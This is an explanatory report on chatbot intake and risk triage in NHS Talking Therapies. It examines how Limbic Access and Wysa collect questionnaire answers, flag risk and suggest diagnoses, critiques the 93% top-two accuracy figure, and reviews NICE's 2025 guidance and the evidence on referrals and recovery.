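# Chatbot intake and risk triage in mental health services, and the clinician review that follows

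## How people reach NHS Talking Therapies and who assesses them

Some mental health services let people ask for treatment by answering a chatbot's questions about who they are, what is troubling them, how bad it is and whether they have thought of harming themselves. The software turns the answers into a report with symptom scores and, if the answers suggest danger, a warning. A clinician then assesses the person, usually days or weeks later. The best documented case is NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for anxiety and depression in England, which uses two such products, Limbic Access and the Wysa Digital Referral Assistant.

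What the clinician adds once a chatbot has already reported risk and severity depends a good deal on who the clinician is, when they look at the referral, and what they have to ask again.

### What the service treats

NHS Talking Therapies began as a national programme in 2008, after two pilot projects, and was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies until 2023. It follows NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), whose current version dates from March 2024. The programme treats conditions that one therapist can treat without a wider team, including depression, generalised anxiety disorder, panic disorder, agoraphobia, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), social anxiety disorder, health anxiety and phobias. It does not treat psychosis, bipolar disorder, eating disorders or personality disorders, but a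 person with one of them may still get help if anxiety or depression is the main problem.

NHS England tells services not to exclude people automatically for having suicidal thoughts, which are often part of depression and anxiety, or for a past suicide attempt. If a person has clear plans or intends to act, the service should follow its risk protocol and bring in specialist help.

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25* recorded 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2025, slightly below the 1.83 million of the year before. About 1.21 million referrals "accessed" the service, and 670,419 completed a course of treatment, which means two or more sessions. These figures do not all follow the same group of referrals, and an appointment that staff record purely as an assessment does not count as access, so the gap of 600,000 between referrals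 and access is not a count of people whom no clinician met. Demand has stayed high since, with 158,140 new referrals in June 2026 alone, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026).

### Stepped care and the psychological wellbeing practitioner

The service follows stepped care, the principle that people should get the least intrusive treatment likely to help them and move to a more intensive one if it fails. Low-intensity treatment is mostly guided self-help, in which the patient works through written or online material drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with regular support from a practitioner. High-intensity treatment is a full course of therapy with a therapist trained in the method used.

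People with PTSD or social anxiety disorder should skip the lower step and start with high-intensity therapy, because the evidence for anything lighter is weak. People with more severe depression generally should too. Choosing the right treatment therefore depends heavily on the problem descriptor, the recorded name of the condition to be treated. A person with PTSD who is recorded as having only depression may spend weeks on the wrong treatment. NHS England says that mental health practitioners are fairly good at detecting depression but often miss anxiety disorders, and cites a 2014 national survey in which fewer than a quarter of people with an anxiety disorder had ever had it recognised by a professional.

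Psychological wellbeing practitioners (PWPs) deliver low-intensity treatment and carry out many of the first assessments. Health Education England's *National Curriculum for Psychological Wellbeing Practitioner (PWP) Programmes* (2022) sets out their training, which usually takes a year full-time and includes 45 days of teaching and directed practice. Entrants need no previous clinical experience in mental health. Trainees must complete at least 80 hours of contact with patients, 40 of them on assessment, and spend an hour each week reviewing their cases with a supervisor.

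Once qualified, a full-time PWP works towards 18 to 20 hours of patient contact a week. NHS England reports that PWPs often move into high-intensity training after a very short period in the role. It urges them to stay for three years and will not fund further training until two years after they qualify. The clinician who receives a chatbot's report can therefore easily be in their first or second year of practice. PWPs also have to recognise PTSD and social anxiety disorder at assessment, although they are not allowed to treat either.

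### Referral and triage

In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, examined what it calls digital front doors for NHS Talking Therapies. These are chatbots and similar online tools that collect information before the first assessment. A team at the University of Liverpool reviewed the evidence for NICE and asked eight experts how referrals move through services in practice. The team's account, in NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), is the fullest description of what happens before a patient speaks to a clinician.

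GPs, hospitals, other mental health teams and community organisations can refer people to NHS Talking Therapies. People can also refer themselves without involving a GP, though a GP may advise a patient to self-refer or sit with them while they do it. NHS England encourages self-referral, partly because people who refer themselves are more representative of the local population in ethnicity and are more likely to have PTSD, OCD or social anxiety disorder. Referrals may arrive by letter, telephone, email, paper or online form, or through a digital front door, and how much the service knows about a new referral varies with the method.

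Staff then carry out triage, a check based on the referral information, before the first assessment. Triage involves several judgements that are easy to confuse.

Risk, the possibility that the person will come to harm or harm someone else, takes priority. If the referral raises a concern, a health professional contacts the person to make sure they are safe, find out more and direct them to the right service, which may be a crisis team.

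Eligibility depends on a person's age and where their GP practice is, so software can determine it from two answers.

Suitability, by contrast, takes judgement, because it depends on whether the treatments on offer fit the person's difficulties. The Liverpool team explains that someone dependent on alcohol would generally go to a drug and alcohol service, whereas someone who drinks as a short-term way of coping with a psychological problem might do well in Talking Therapies. Another service is also usually more suitable for someone with a long-standing diagnosis of bipolar disorder, but a patient whose medication has been managed by specialists for years, and who now wants help with anxiety, would be suitable for Talking Therapies.

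Severity, or how intense the symptoms are, is a separate matter. It mainly affects which step of treatment a person needs, and a high score is not a reason to refuse anyone. In 2022/23, patients whose main problem was depression scored an average of 17.2 out of 27 on the service's depression questionnaire.

Who makes these judgements differs from one provider to another. The experts described three arrangements, as examples of current practice:

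- Staff contact the person and book an appointment, and the clinician deals with risk, eligibility and suitability there.
- An administrator checks eligibility and suitability and passes the referral to a health professional only on seeing a red flag, such as a sign that the person may need urgent care. Otherwise the person books an appointment.
- A health professional reads the referral for risk, eligibility and suitability, and only then does the service offer an appointment or decline to.

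"Clinician review" therefore means different things in different services. Where all review is left to the appointment, it may be thorough, with most of an hour for questions, but it comes late. Where an administrator sorts the referrals, a clinician sees early only those that a person or software has flagged. The rest go straight to booking, and no clinician checks them for unmentioned risk until the appointment. A clinician who reads every referral can catch what a form or an administrator missed, but only from what the person chose to write down. NHS England does require all services that collect questionnaires remotely before a session to have a system for spotting and acting on any risk in the answers, even if the person never attends.

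According to the Liverpool team, people whom a service finds ineligible or unsuitable at triage get no clinical assessment, and the service writes to them and their GP to explain why. The manual says all patients should have an assessment with a clinician. Clinical experts told NICE's committee that services depart from the manual when they turn people away at triage and no clinician has formally assessed them.

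### The initial clinical assessment

Everyone who passes triage gets an initial clinical assessment, usually by telephone. The experts say it takes 45 to 60 minutes, while NICE's scoping document gives 30 to 45. The clinician verifies the referral information and asks screening questions, which should cover every condition the service treats. The clinician and patient then discuss the patient's problems, circumstances and aims, and agree what to work on. The clinician may then record a problem descriptor, which NHS England explicitly says nobody should allocate before a full clinician-led assessment, whatever information a digital front door has collected.

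Clinicians assessing risk do more than check a warning. NHS England asks for a full picture of the person's psychological and social situation, leading to an agreed safety plan. The plan sets out what the person will do, and whom they will turn to, if things get worse. Every patient should have one, however low the risk appears. Clinicians should not grade people as low, medium or high risk.

After the appointment, people either go on to treatment or leave the service. Some need only advice, and others need signposting (directing to another service, such as a specialist mental health team or a debt adviser). The clinician may discuss the case with a senior colleague before deciding, and some people need a second assessment.

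### The two questionnaires

Much of what a chatbot reports about severity comes from two short questionnaires that the service used long before chatbots arrived. The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression and the GAD-7 seven symptoms of anxiety. For each symptom the person states how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the answers add up to a total. The conventional bands, with the service's own thresholds for a clinical case, are these:

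| | PHQ-9 (0–27) | GAD-7 (0–21) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | (no such band) |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |
| Clinical case in NHS Talking Therapies | 10 or more | 8 or more |

The service uses the case thresholds mainly to measure recovery. A patient counts as recovered if they score above the threshold on either questionnaire at the start of treatment and below it on both at the end. The GAD-7 threshold falls in the middle of the mild band.

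Neither total shows which condition a person has. Most people who come to the service have raised scores, and NHS England warns that this does not necessarily mean they have clinical depression or generalised anxiety disorder. NHS England's *Service standards* list symptoms that the GAD-7 leaves out, including the intrusive memories of PTSD, the obsessions and compulsions of OCD, and the fear and avoidance of social situations. A sizeable share of people disabled by social anxiety score below the GAD-7 threshold because they have arranged their lives to avoid what frightens them. The service has more specific questionnaires for these conditions, but somebody has to suspect the condition before choosing the right one.

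The last question on the PHQ-9, item 9, is about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. It contributes at most 3 of the 27 points, so anyone looking for risk has to read it separately from the total. A person who has such thoughts nearly every day but reports no other symptom scores 3, in the minimal band. If every other symptom is at its worst, a person can score 24, in the middle of the severe band, without having any such thoughts.

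The item combines a passive wish to be dead and thoughts of self-harm in one question, and it does not cover plans or intent, which the service uses as its threshold. NHS England lets clinicians use the item as part of a wider assessment, but regards standard risk questions as very poor predictors on their own.

Scores also go out of date. The Liverpool team says the service should collect the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 again if the assessment takes place more than two weeks after the person filled them in, which is also the period the questions cover. This rule probably applies often. *Mental Health Services* (Ahmed, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, gave the mean wait from referral to first appointment as 21.5 days in 2024/25, and reported 118,988 open referrals still without a first appointment at the end of December 2025. The national standard allows longer waits, with three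 quarters of those who go on to a course of treatment expected to have their first session within six weeks.

Patients can update their scores without a clinician asking the questions. NHS England strongly recommends that they complete questionnaires online before a session, and some systems text them a link. The two-week rule does not cover anything else the person told the chatbot, such as a typed description of their problems or an answer about past self-harm. A PWP may therefore begin the call with scores from that morning and an account of risk that is three weeks old.

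## How the chatbots collect answers, flag risk and suggest a problem

Limbic Access uses a person's answers to flag risk, score symptoms and suggest which condition the person has. It does each by a different method. Its London maker, Limbic, advertises an accuracy of about 93%, but that figure applies only to the suggested condition. Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant also flags risk and scores symptoms, but NICE's descriptions of it do not mention a suggested condition.

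### A Limbic Access referral, step by step

People can open the chatbot on a local service's website at any hour, and most use it on a phone. They answer by typing, tapping buttons and ticking boxes. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) describes the sequence used in nine services run by one provider, Everyturn Mental Health.

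The person first gives their age and location, and the chatbot directs anyone outside the service's age range or area elsewhere. Everyone else then gives contact details and demographic information, which is enough for a referral. They can submit the referral at this point or go on to clinical questions about their mental health. In the Everyturn data from November 2021 to August 2022, 97% of 21,546 people also completed the clinical questions.

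Limbic later gave NICE lower figures, perhaps because the newer version has more questions. Of 15,371 referrals to four services, 83% were complete, so about one in six reached the service with some clinical answers missing. Another 3,833 people started a referral but never submitted it, some because they were ineligible.

The clinical part includes the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a free-text description of the person's symptoms. It also includes the Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS), which measures how much a person's problems interfere with work, home life and relationships. Other questions cover phobias, alcohol and drug use, medication, employment and long-term physical conditions. A machine-learning model then chooses up to two more questionnaires about particular anxiety disorders, according to the trial registration reproduced in Veeva's *Evaluate treatment outcomes for AI enabled information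 collection tool for clinical assessments*. Limbic says a referral takes about nine minutes, or eleven for people with a physical disability.

Limbic Access has included a machine-learning model since January 2023, when it became a Class IIa medical device. The earlier version had no machine learning and asked pre-set clinical questions. Both peer-reviewed studies in NICE's evidence review examined that earlier version, although the paper by Rollwage and colleagues calls it an AI solution throughout.

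### What the clinician receives

The software adds the answers to the service's patient record system as a structured report. Clinicians can read it there or through a browser extension that lays a clearer view over the record. Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, a paper from Limbic, give its contents in this order:

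1. a label identifying the referral as Limbic's, with the person's risk level
2. the primary and secondary problems that the model suggests
3. what the person hopes to get from support
4. the conditions for which the person's scores pass a clinical threshold
5. the problem that the person named as their main concern
6. questionnaire scores, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7
7. contact details and demographic information

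A clinician who reads from the top therefore meets the software's view of the problem before the patient's own.

Limbic's 2024 description to NICE is slightly different and more detailed. In it, the report begins with short tags, such as "veteran", "diabetes" or "high/low risk", which services use to decide whom to see first. NHS England tells clinicians not to grade people as high or low risk. Each suggested diagnosis comes with a reason, such as a score above the threshold on a particular questionnaire. If the person was not given one of the anxiety questionnaires, the report marks it "not administered" so that nobody mistakes a blank for a low score.

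The risk section repeats the risk level and gives the evidence for it: the score on item 9, any worrying words or phrases the software detected in the free text (quoted verbatim), and whether the person said they could keep themselves safe.

If a person indicates acute risk, such as suicidal intent, the chatbot directs them to emergency services straight away and sends a "crisis alert" to the service, as Mircea and colleagues describe. The company also told NICE that the chatbot can direct people to a more appropriate service because of risk or crisis, age, or GP location. Rollwage and colleagues had described redirection in the earlier version as unrelated to mental health symptoms. It is unclear whether a person redirected because of a crisis still has an open referral.

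How quickly an alert leads to help depends on when staff read it. At Mind Matters, a Surrey service that uses Limbic Access, 42% of referrals in 2021–22 arrived between 5pm and 9am. Anyone in crisis during those hours may have only the emergency number on the screen until morning. NICE's reviewers recorded that the alert goes to clinical staff, but the published descriptions do not specify how soon staff must act on it.

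### Risk flag, severity score and suggested problem

The outputs sit close together in the report, but they answer different questions.

| Output | What it uses | How the software produces it | What services use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk flag | Item 9, phrases in the free text, whether the person says they can keep safe | Phrase detection and rules, which the published descriptions give only in outline | Deciding whom to contact urgently |
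| Severity score | Answers to the PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WSAS | Addition, with fixed cut-offs | Judging the intensity of treatment and, in some services, the length of the assessment |
| Suggested problem | Free text, questionnaire scores, demographic information and "behavioural indicators" | A machine-learning model, followed by clinical rules | Choosing extra questionnaires and preparing the clinician |

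The severity score is the simplest output. Two people who give the same answers always get the same total, and a clinician can check it by hand. But the score can affect the assessment before anyone has checked it. Everyturn used symptom severity and risk factors to decide how long an assessment to book, with shorter slots for milder cases. Wysa told NICE that one service using its tool booked 30 minutes instead of the standard 60 for 91% of the people who had answered all the clinical questions. In services that work this way, a person who plays down their symptoms may get a shorter assessment, which gives the clinician less time to find out.

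### What the 93% measures

Limbic's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Assessments in Talking Therapies Through Machine Learning* (2024) describes how the model uses the person's answers to calculate a probability for each of eight common diagnostic categories and ranks the categories by probability. The top two determine which extra anxiety questionnaires the person gets. Clinical rules then combine the new scores with the person's other scores to choose the primary and secondary problems suggested in the report.

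Limbic counts the model as correct if the person's actual diagnosis is one of the two at the top of the ranking:

accuracy = people whose diagnosis is in the model's top two ÷ all people tested

The company calculated this on three datasets. The result was 93.5% on historical records of 18,278 people, 94.2% on data the company collected prospectively from 2,557 people, and 92.5% on 890 people who used the live system. The total of 21,725 people is a large sample for this field, and the results differ by less than two percentage points.

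Allowing two guesses makes sense because the model was built to choose questionnaires. Including an unnecessary one does little harm, while leaving out the right one could hide the person's main problem. But allowing two guesses is a generous way to measure diagnostic accuracy. If a person has social anxiety disorder and the model ranks depression first and social anxiety second, that counts as a success, although a clinician who looked only at the first suggestion would start with the wrong condition.

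Guessing would also achieve part of the 93%. Picking two of the eight categories at random would be right a quarter of the time, and always picking the two most common would do better because the categories are not equally common. If 60% of patients had depression or generalised anxiety disorder (an invented figure), a program that gave everyone those two answers would score 60% without using any information about them. The model's contribution is the difference between its score and that baseline.

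A clinician's diagnosis is also an imperfect standard for judging the model. If a clinician records depression and overlooks PTSD, only a suggestion of depression counts as correct. In the live data, some clinicians may also have seen the software's suggestion before they settled on a diagnosis, which would make the two more likely to agree.

Limbic has since run other tests and reported them to NICE. One, on data from 46,413 patients and nine conditions, gave 92.5%. Another, on 773 patients, compared the model with the diagnosis at the end of treatment. The model matched that diagnosis in 93.7% of cases, and clinicians at the first assessment matched it in 85.1%. This is better evidence than agreement with the diagnosis at a first appointment, because by the end of treatment the clinician has had weeks to notice a mistake. But if the model again had two guesses and the clinician one, the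 comparison favours the model.

Limbic's marketing omits the qualification. Its current page for NHS services advertises "92% diagnostic reliability", and its *Our Science* claims 92% "diagnostic accuracy" and says this is better than humans. A reader would naturally take either phrase to mean that the software names the right condition nine times out of ten.

None of these figures measures how well the chatbot detects risk. The conditions Limbic listed for NICE are depression, generalised anxiety, panic disorder, PTSD, OCD, eating disorders, health anxiety, specific phobia and social phobia. The list does not include suicidal intent, self-harm or danger from a partner. The model could place the correct diagnosis in its top two for every patient even if the risk flag missed everyone who was planning suicide.

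### One invented referral

Dana, 34, was in a car crash in the spring. She opens the chatbot on her local service's website at ten on a Sunday evening, gives her age, GP practice and contact details, and agrees to answer the clinical questions. She types in the free-text box: "Since the accident I can't drive, I keep seeing it happen, and honestly the kids would manage better without me."

Her PHQ-9 total is 14 and her GAD-7 total is 12, both moderate. She answers "not at all" to item 9 of the PHQ-9, which asks about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and says she can keep herself safe.

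The model gives PTSD a probability of 0.48, depression 0.30, generalised anxiety disorder 0.12 and the remaining categories a combined 0.10. PTSD and depression are the two most probable problems. The PHQ-9 already covers depression, so Dana gets one extra questionnaire, on PTSD, and scores above its threshold. The report lists PTSD as the suggested primary problem and depression as the secondary one. Dana's standard scores alone would not have indicated PTSD or the high-intensity therapy it requires.

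If the software detects "better without me" at the end of Dana's sentence, those words appear in the risk section beside an item 9 score of 0. The clinician can see that the two conflict and knows to ask about it. If the software misses the words, the section shows a score of 0, no phrases and Dana's statement that she is safe. Her full sentence is still in the record, but nothing draws attention to it. Where an administrator sorts the referrals, a clinician might not read it for weeks.

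The other outputs cannot make up for this, because Dana's PHQ-9 total and the suggestion of PTSD are the same in both cases. If a clinician later confirms PTSD, her referral counts among the 93%.

Phrase detection can miss people at risk and flag people who are not. People refer to suicide indirectly, misspell words or write in a second language, and no list covers every way of saying it. A list that contains "killed himself" would also flag a man who writes that he is grieving because his brother killed himself. Software that considers the surrounding words can reduce both kinds of error, but testing is needed to show how well either product does this.

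If Dana had typed that she intended to kill herself that night, and the software had recognised it, it would have immediately directed her to emergency services and sent a crisis alert to the mental health service.

### How Wysa's tool differs, and where Censeo stands

Wysa's tool takes only self-referrals and works in two stages. The person first gives demographic details, using a built-in address and GP finder. The chatbot immediately directs anyone outside the service's age range or area elsewhere. If the service accepts the referral, the person completes the PHQ-9, GAD-7, WSAS and the other standard questions, with mindfulness exercises along the way. Wysa told NICE that age and GP location are the only grounds for refusal and that health professionals review every referral.

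The tool searches free text for signs of self-harm and domestic violence. It combines natural language processing (software that analyses ordinary writing) with rules that match phrases linked to risk. The search for domestic violence adds to what the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 cover, since neither has a question about danger from another person.

Each service can change the questions, their order and the flags that go into the patient record. This lets a service match the flags to what its staff can follow up. But the same sentence from a patient might raise a flag in one part of England and not in another, and the results of testing the tool in one service may not apply to the next.

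Censeo, from Psyomics, is an adaptive questionnaire that draws on more than 1,200 questions about 15 conditions. It rates each condition as possible, probable or highly likely, and emails the assessing team if a person's priority is high or very high. When Psyomics replied to NICE's reviewers, specialist mental health services were using Censeo. No NHS Talking Therapies service was using it, but the company expected some to start during 2025. In January 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's medical device regulator, decided that Psyomics had registered Censeo in the wrong class and had not provided adequate evidence that it was safe and effective. NICE's *Information about the technologies* covers Limbic Access and Wysa's tool but not Censeo.

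### What is public about the flagging rules

Published descriptions of Limbic Access show that the risk section draws on item 9, detected phrases and the question about keeping safe. They do not specify whether the software detects phrases from a list, or which phrases would be on it. They also do not specify what score on item 9 raises the risk level, what threshold triggers a crisis alert, or how the software handles conflicting answers like Dana's. A person's assurance that they can keep safe might lower the risk level or might only appear beside it. The difference matters because people who want to hide their intentions can easily give that assurance.

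The general method behind Wysa's tool is public, as is the fact that services set their own criteria, but the published material does not include the phrases or the local settings. NICE's reviewers found it unclear whether or how services had customised any of the tools in the studies they examined. The concerns that experts raised with them included how the AI handles "risky utterances" from patients.

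Companies have some reason to keep a phrase list private, because competitors could copy it and a person who knew it could avoid the words. Neither reason applies to the rule for combining the answers. A clinician who doesn't know that rule cannot tell whether "low risk" means that the person denied suicidal thoughts, that the software found no worrying phrase, or that it found one but something else outweighed it. The clinician has to check the item 9 score and the free text to find out.

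### Scale, and the arrival of language models

By NICE's review in early 2025, Limbic Access had processed more than 350,000 referrals, and about 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services were using it. Limbic now reports over 500,000 patients and 45% of services. Wysa told NICE that its tool had handled 186,179 referrals, and named Dorset, Coventry and Warwickshire, and Lancashire and South Cumbria among the areas using it.

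Price is a minor obstacle to adoption. NICE lists Limbic Access at between £4.20 and £6.59 a referral, depending on volume, and Wysa's tool at between £1.39 and £3.90 a referral, plus £10,180 to set up. NICE's reviewers estimated that an average service gets 11,801 referrals a year and might receive between 4,834 and 7,435 of them through a digital front door. Where a service has adopted a chatbot, its report can quickly become the usual starting point for an assessment. Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 psychological wellbeing practitioners in nine services that use Limbic Access, and 59% said most of their recent assessments had come with information from the tool.

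Limbic's products now also use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Limbic says its own software, the "Limbic Layer", sits between the user and an LLM. The layer checks each message before the LLM can reply and may refer someone who seems at risk to a human instead. It also screens the LLM's replies before the user sees them. Limbic's *The most proven AI in mental healthcare* describes all of the company's technology in the same way and lists separate "agents" for intake, triage and therapy. Intake is available by phone as well as online.

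It is less clear whether Limbic Access, the referral chatbot on NHS websites, works like this. The description Mircea and colleagues published in April 2026 includes typing, buttons, checkboxes and a machine-learning model, but no LLM. Limbic Care, a separate app that supports people between therapy sessions or while they wait, does use LLMs, as the trial report *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* explains.

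Whether a chatbot uses a fixed script or an LLM affects how it checks for risk. With a fixed script, everyone gets the same question about suicidal thoughts in the same words, and evidence gathered one year still applies the next. An LLM could follow up a remark like Dana's by asking what she meant, which no phrase list can do. But its wording could vary from one person to another, and results from the scripted version would not show how well the LLM detects danger.

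## The case that the chatbot informs and the clinician decides

Many of the people who make, buy and evaluate intake chatbots see them as better referral forms. The software asks questions that somebody would have to ask anyway, every eligible person still speaks to a clinician, and anyone who would rather not use the chatbot can telephone. NICE's committee and both companies hold versions of this view. Services also like the tools for practical reasons. NHS England's *Using an AI chatbot to streamline mental health referrals*, a case study of the Surrey service Mind Matters, presents Limbic Access as a way to reduce administrative work and replace a long form that put patients off.

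This position is strongest when chatbot intake is compared with what services did before. Rollwage and colleagues point out that NHS Talking Therapies services did not usually collect the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 at referral. If Dana had filled in a web form with only her name, GP and telephone number, nobody at the service would have known about the crash or her remark about the children until the assessment. A chatbot that recognised only half of such remarks would still alert the service to some people earlier. The others would be no worse off if the clinician still asked them everything he or she would have asked without the chatbot, and most of the argument depends on that condition.

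Some services were already collecting more than a name and number. NICE surveyed people who had used NHS Talking Therapies, and 82% of the 433 respondents said the service had asked them for details in advance, mainly by telephone or online. Where the chatbot replaces a call from a member of staff, it removes a conversation in which the staff member might have heard that the person was in trouble.

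### What NICE recommended

NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information*, published on 24 July 2025, allows NHS services to use Limbic Access and Wysa's tool for people aged 16 and over while the companies collect more evidence. It is an early value assessment, which NICE issues for promising technologies that do not yet have the evidence for routine use. NICE also considered a third product, AskFirst, but made no recommendation because its maker, Sensely, supplied no information.

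The permission lasts three years, until mid-2028. Services can pay for the tools from ordinary NHS funds, but the companies must arrange funding for the research. The companies had six months to confirm that agreements were in place, and they must report to NICE every year and submit their results at the end. If they do not, NICE may withdraw the guidance. Each tool also needs the appropriate regulatory approvals.

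According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, even a chatbot that saved no time would justify its licence fee if it added only 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years per referral, at a threshold of £20,000 per year of full health. That is about two and a half hours of full health per person. Nobody has measured whether the real effect is that large.

NICE assessed the tools only as ways of collecting information. Limbic Access also suggests what problem a person has, but NICE did not assess that function because the NHS manual reserves problem descriptors for a clinician-led assessment. The suggestion still appears in the clinician's report. A service that cites the guidance in support of Limbic Access is therefore relying on an assessment of only part of the product.

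NICE first described the project as an evaluation of tools "to pre-assess people", but later gave it a narrower title, about tools to gather information. In NICE's *Draft Guidance Themed Comments*, a record of the consultation, Limbic complained that the new title implied "a more passive, administrative function", and pointed out that gathering information still influences clinical decisions. The company had a commercial reason to object, since its stricter regulatory status is worth more if the tools do clinical work. But it also assured NICE that its product does not decide who can have treatment. Both statements can be true, and together they describe a tool with more influence on clinical decisions than a form has.

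The guidance has barely changed since. NICE has changed its reference number from HTE30 to HTG756, and the only amendment NICE lists is a minor one from July 2025, which removed Censeo from the description of the technologies. In May 2026 NICE was still offering the original evidence plan.

### Why the committee judged the tools low risk

The committee's main reason was that the software helps a healthcare professional and makes no clinical judgement on its own. The committee also relied on the other referral routes, users' high satisfaction, the companies' duty to follow a national clinical safety process, and their assurance that the tools do not automatically exclude people.

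These reasons are not equally good. Other routes protect people who can tell that a chatbot will not suit them, such as someone who reads little English. They don't help a person who completes the referral but whose risk the software misses, because neither that person nor the service knows about the error. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness, because people gave them just after finishing their referral, before any clinician had checked how the software had interpreted their answers.

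The committee assumed that the clinician decides independently. It had no count of how often either tool missed someone at risk. It also noted a lack of evidence about what happens to people who cannot get into the service or whom the tools send elsewhere.

The limited evidence came mostly from the companies. NICE had ten sources on Limbic Access, including two large peer-reviewed studies. Its three sources on Wysa's tool were all replies from the company. Most of the published papers' authors had ties to Limbic. NICE described the overall quality of evidence for the two products as broadly comparable, which Limbic called "dangerously misleading". NICE kept the description, explaining that it referred to where most of the information came from, but accepted that only Limbic had peer-reviewed studies.

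The sharpest criticism came from NHS England, which runs the programme and wants the tools to succeed. It told NICE that its main concern was whether clinicians would identify the right problem, and that the draft barely dealt with this. It hoped that advance information would help clinicians spot conditions they often miss, but feared that the way the software selects and presents that information could make a wrong diagnosis more likely. It also wanted better assessments rather than shorter ones, and warned that the NHS might not recognise the guidance unless NICE revised it. NICE added the concern about diagnosis to the final text and changed what it asked the companies to study.

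NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025) describes a study that would test this position. If clinicians use the problems the software suggests, the companies should compare clinicians who see the suggestions with clinicians working alone. They should check both against a structured diagnostic interview, in which a trained interviewer asks set questions about each condition. The chatbot would have improved clinicians' judgement if those who saw its suggestions matched the interview more often, and misled them if they matched it less often.

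The plan does not ask for an equivalent study of risk, and it includes no measure of missed risk. It requires only that companies tell NICE about new safety concerns, but a company cannot report a missed risk until somebody notices it.

Limbic told NICE that randomised trials are rarely feasible for tools like this, because clinicians would know which patients had come through the chatbot. That makes a trial's results harder to interpret, but it doesn't prevent a trial. One option in NICE's plan is a stepped-wedge trial, in which services adopt the tool one after another, usually in random order, and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting.

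### Whether more people come forward

Supporters can also point to people who might never have asked for help. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalised self-referral chatbot* (Habicht et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2024) tested this using about 129,400 referrals. It matched 14 services that had adopted Limbic Access with 14 that had similar numbers of referrals and an ordinary web form, and compared the three months before each launch with the three months after.

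Referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others. According to Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the increase was larger among some groups that use the service less than their needs would suggest. Referrals rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities, with rises of 39% among Asian people and 40% among Black people, and by 179% among non-binary people. The last figure is the least certain because non-binary people make up a small share of referrals, so a few extra people change the percentage a lot.

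If two services each received 1,000 referrals in a quarter, then at these rates the one with the chatbot would receive 1,150 the next quarter and the other 1,060. If the chatbot caused the difference, 90 people asked for help who otherwise would not have. It is fair to weigh those 90 against the people whose risk a chatbot misses, because a service cannot detect risk in someone who never contacts it.

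The services were not randomised, however, so those that bought a chatbot may have differed from the others in ways that also raised referrals. Nearly all the authors worked for Limbic or advised it. The chatbot pops up when someone opens the service's website, while people have to look for a web form. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the chatbot's prominence, which a service could match by moving its web form somewhere easier to see.

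*An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024) is a commentary by a researcher at City, University of London, who declared no conflicts of interest. Sin welcomed the result but asked what it led to. Some patients had said they liked the chatbot because no human was involved, but Sin pointed out that no human was involved in the web forms either. More referrals might also just move the bottleneck to the wait for treatment. The people least likely to refer themselves online include those with more severe symptoms, those in poverty and those without the skills or means to use the internet.

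### Whether patients do better

If better information improves assessment, patients should get more suitable treatment and recover more often. Limbic has published two studies of this, and the reported effect is much larger in one than in the other.

In a study of nine Everyturn services, Rollwage and colleagues compared patients who came through the chatbot with those who came by any other route. Among those who finished treatment, 58% of the chatbot group reached reliable recovery, compared with 27.4% of the others. Reliable recovery requires a substantial fall in symptom scores and a final score below the clinical threshold. In the chatbot group, 5.8% had to move to a more intensive or less intensive treatment, compared with 10.5% of the others.

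The other study, *Conversational AI facilitates mental health assessments* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), compared whole services. The recovery rate rose from about 47% to 49% in 18 services that adopted Limbic Access, while it fell from about 48% to 47% in services elsewhere in England over the same periods. The adopters gained about three percentage points relative to services that had started from a similar rate.

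The second study is more believable. In the first, patients chose their own route, and those who chose the chatbot had milder problems. The researchers adjusted for severity, but they had no information on the age, ethnicity or background of patients who chose other routes. They also could not measure motivation, and someone who completes a long questionnaire late at night may be more ready for therapy than someone whose GP sent them. The second study largely avoids this problem by comparing whole services, which counts everyone treated, however they arrived. It does not remove other differences between the services that adopted the tool and those that did not.

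About a third of Everyturn's referrals came through the chatbot. If the chatbot raised recovery by 30 points for a third of a service's patients, the rate for the whole service would rise by about 10 points. The increase in the second study was two or three points, so most of the gap in the first study probably comes from differences in who used the chatbot.

Rollwage and colleagues also examined why the chatbot might help. Among its users, 58.7% of those who answered the clinical questions recovered, compared with 46.9% of those who skipped them. This fits the idea that clinicians do better with information in advance. But only 153 people who skipped the questions finished treatment, and they may have been busier or more distressed than the others. Answering the questions also made no detectable difference to how often a patient's level of treatment had to change, which is the study's closest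 test of the assessment itself. The researchers suggest that the group was too small to show a difference, and that this version's questions were too general to help with conditions other than depression and generalised anxiety.

NHS England also cautioned NICE that it was "illogical and dangerous" to infer from better average outcomes that diagnosis had improved. A clinician with more time to explain the treatment can make patients more hopeful, which improves results whether or not the diagnosis is right. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, half would normally recover. With the chatbot, the recovery rate rises to 55% among the 80 who have depression or generalised anxiety. It falls to 40% among the 20 who have PTSD or social anxiety disorder, which clinicians now miss more often. Total recoveries still rise from 50 to 52.

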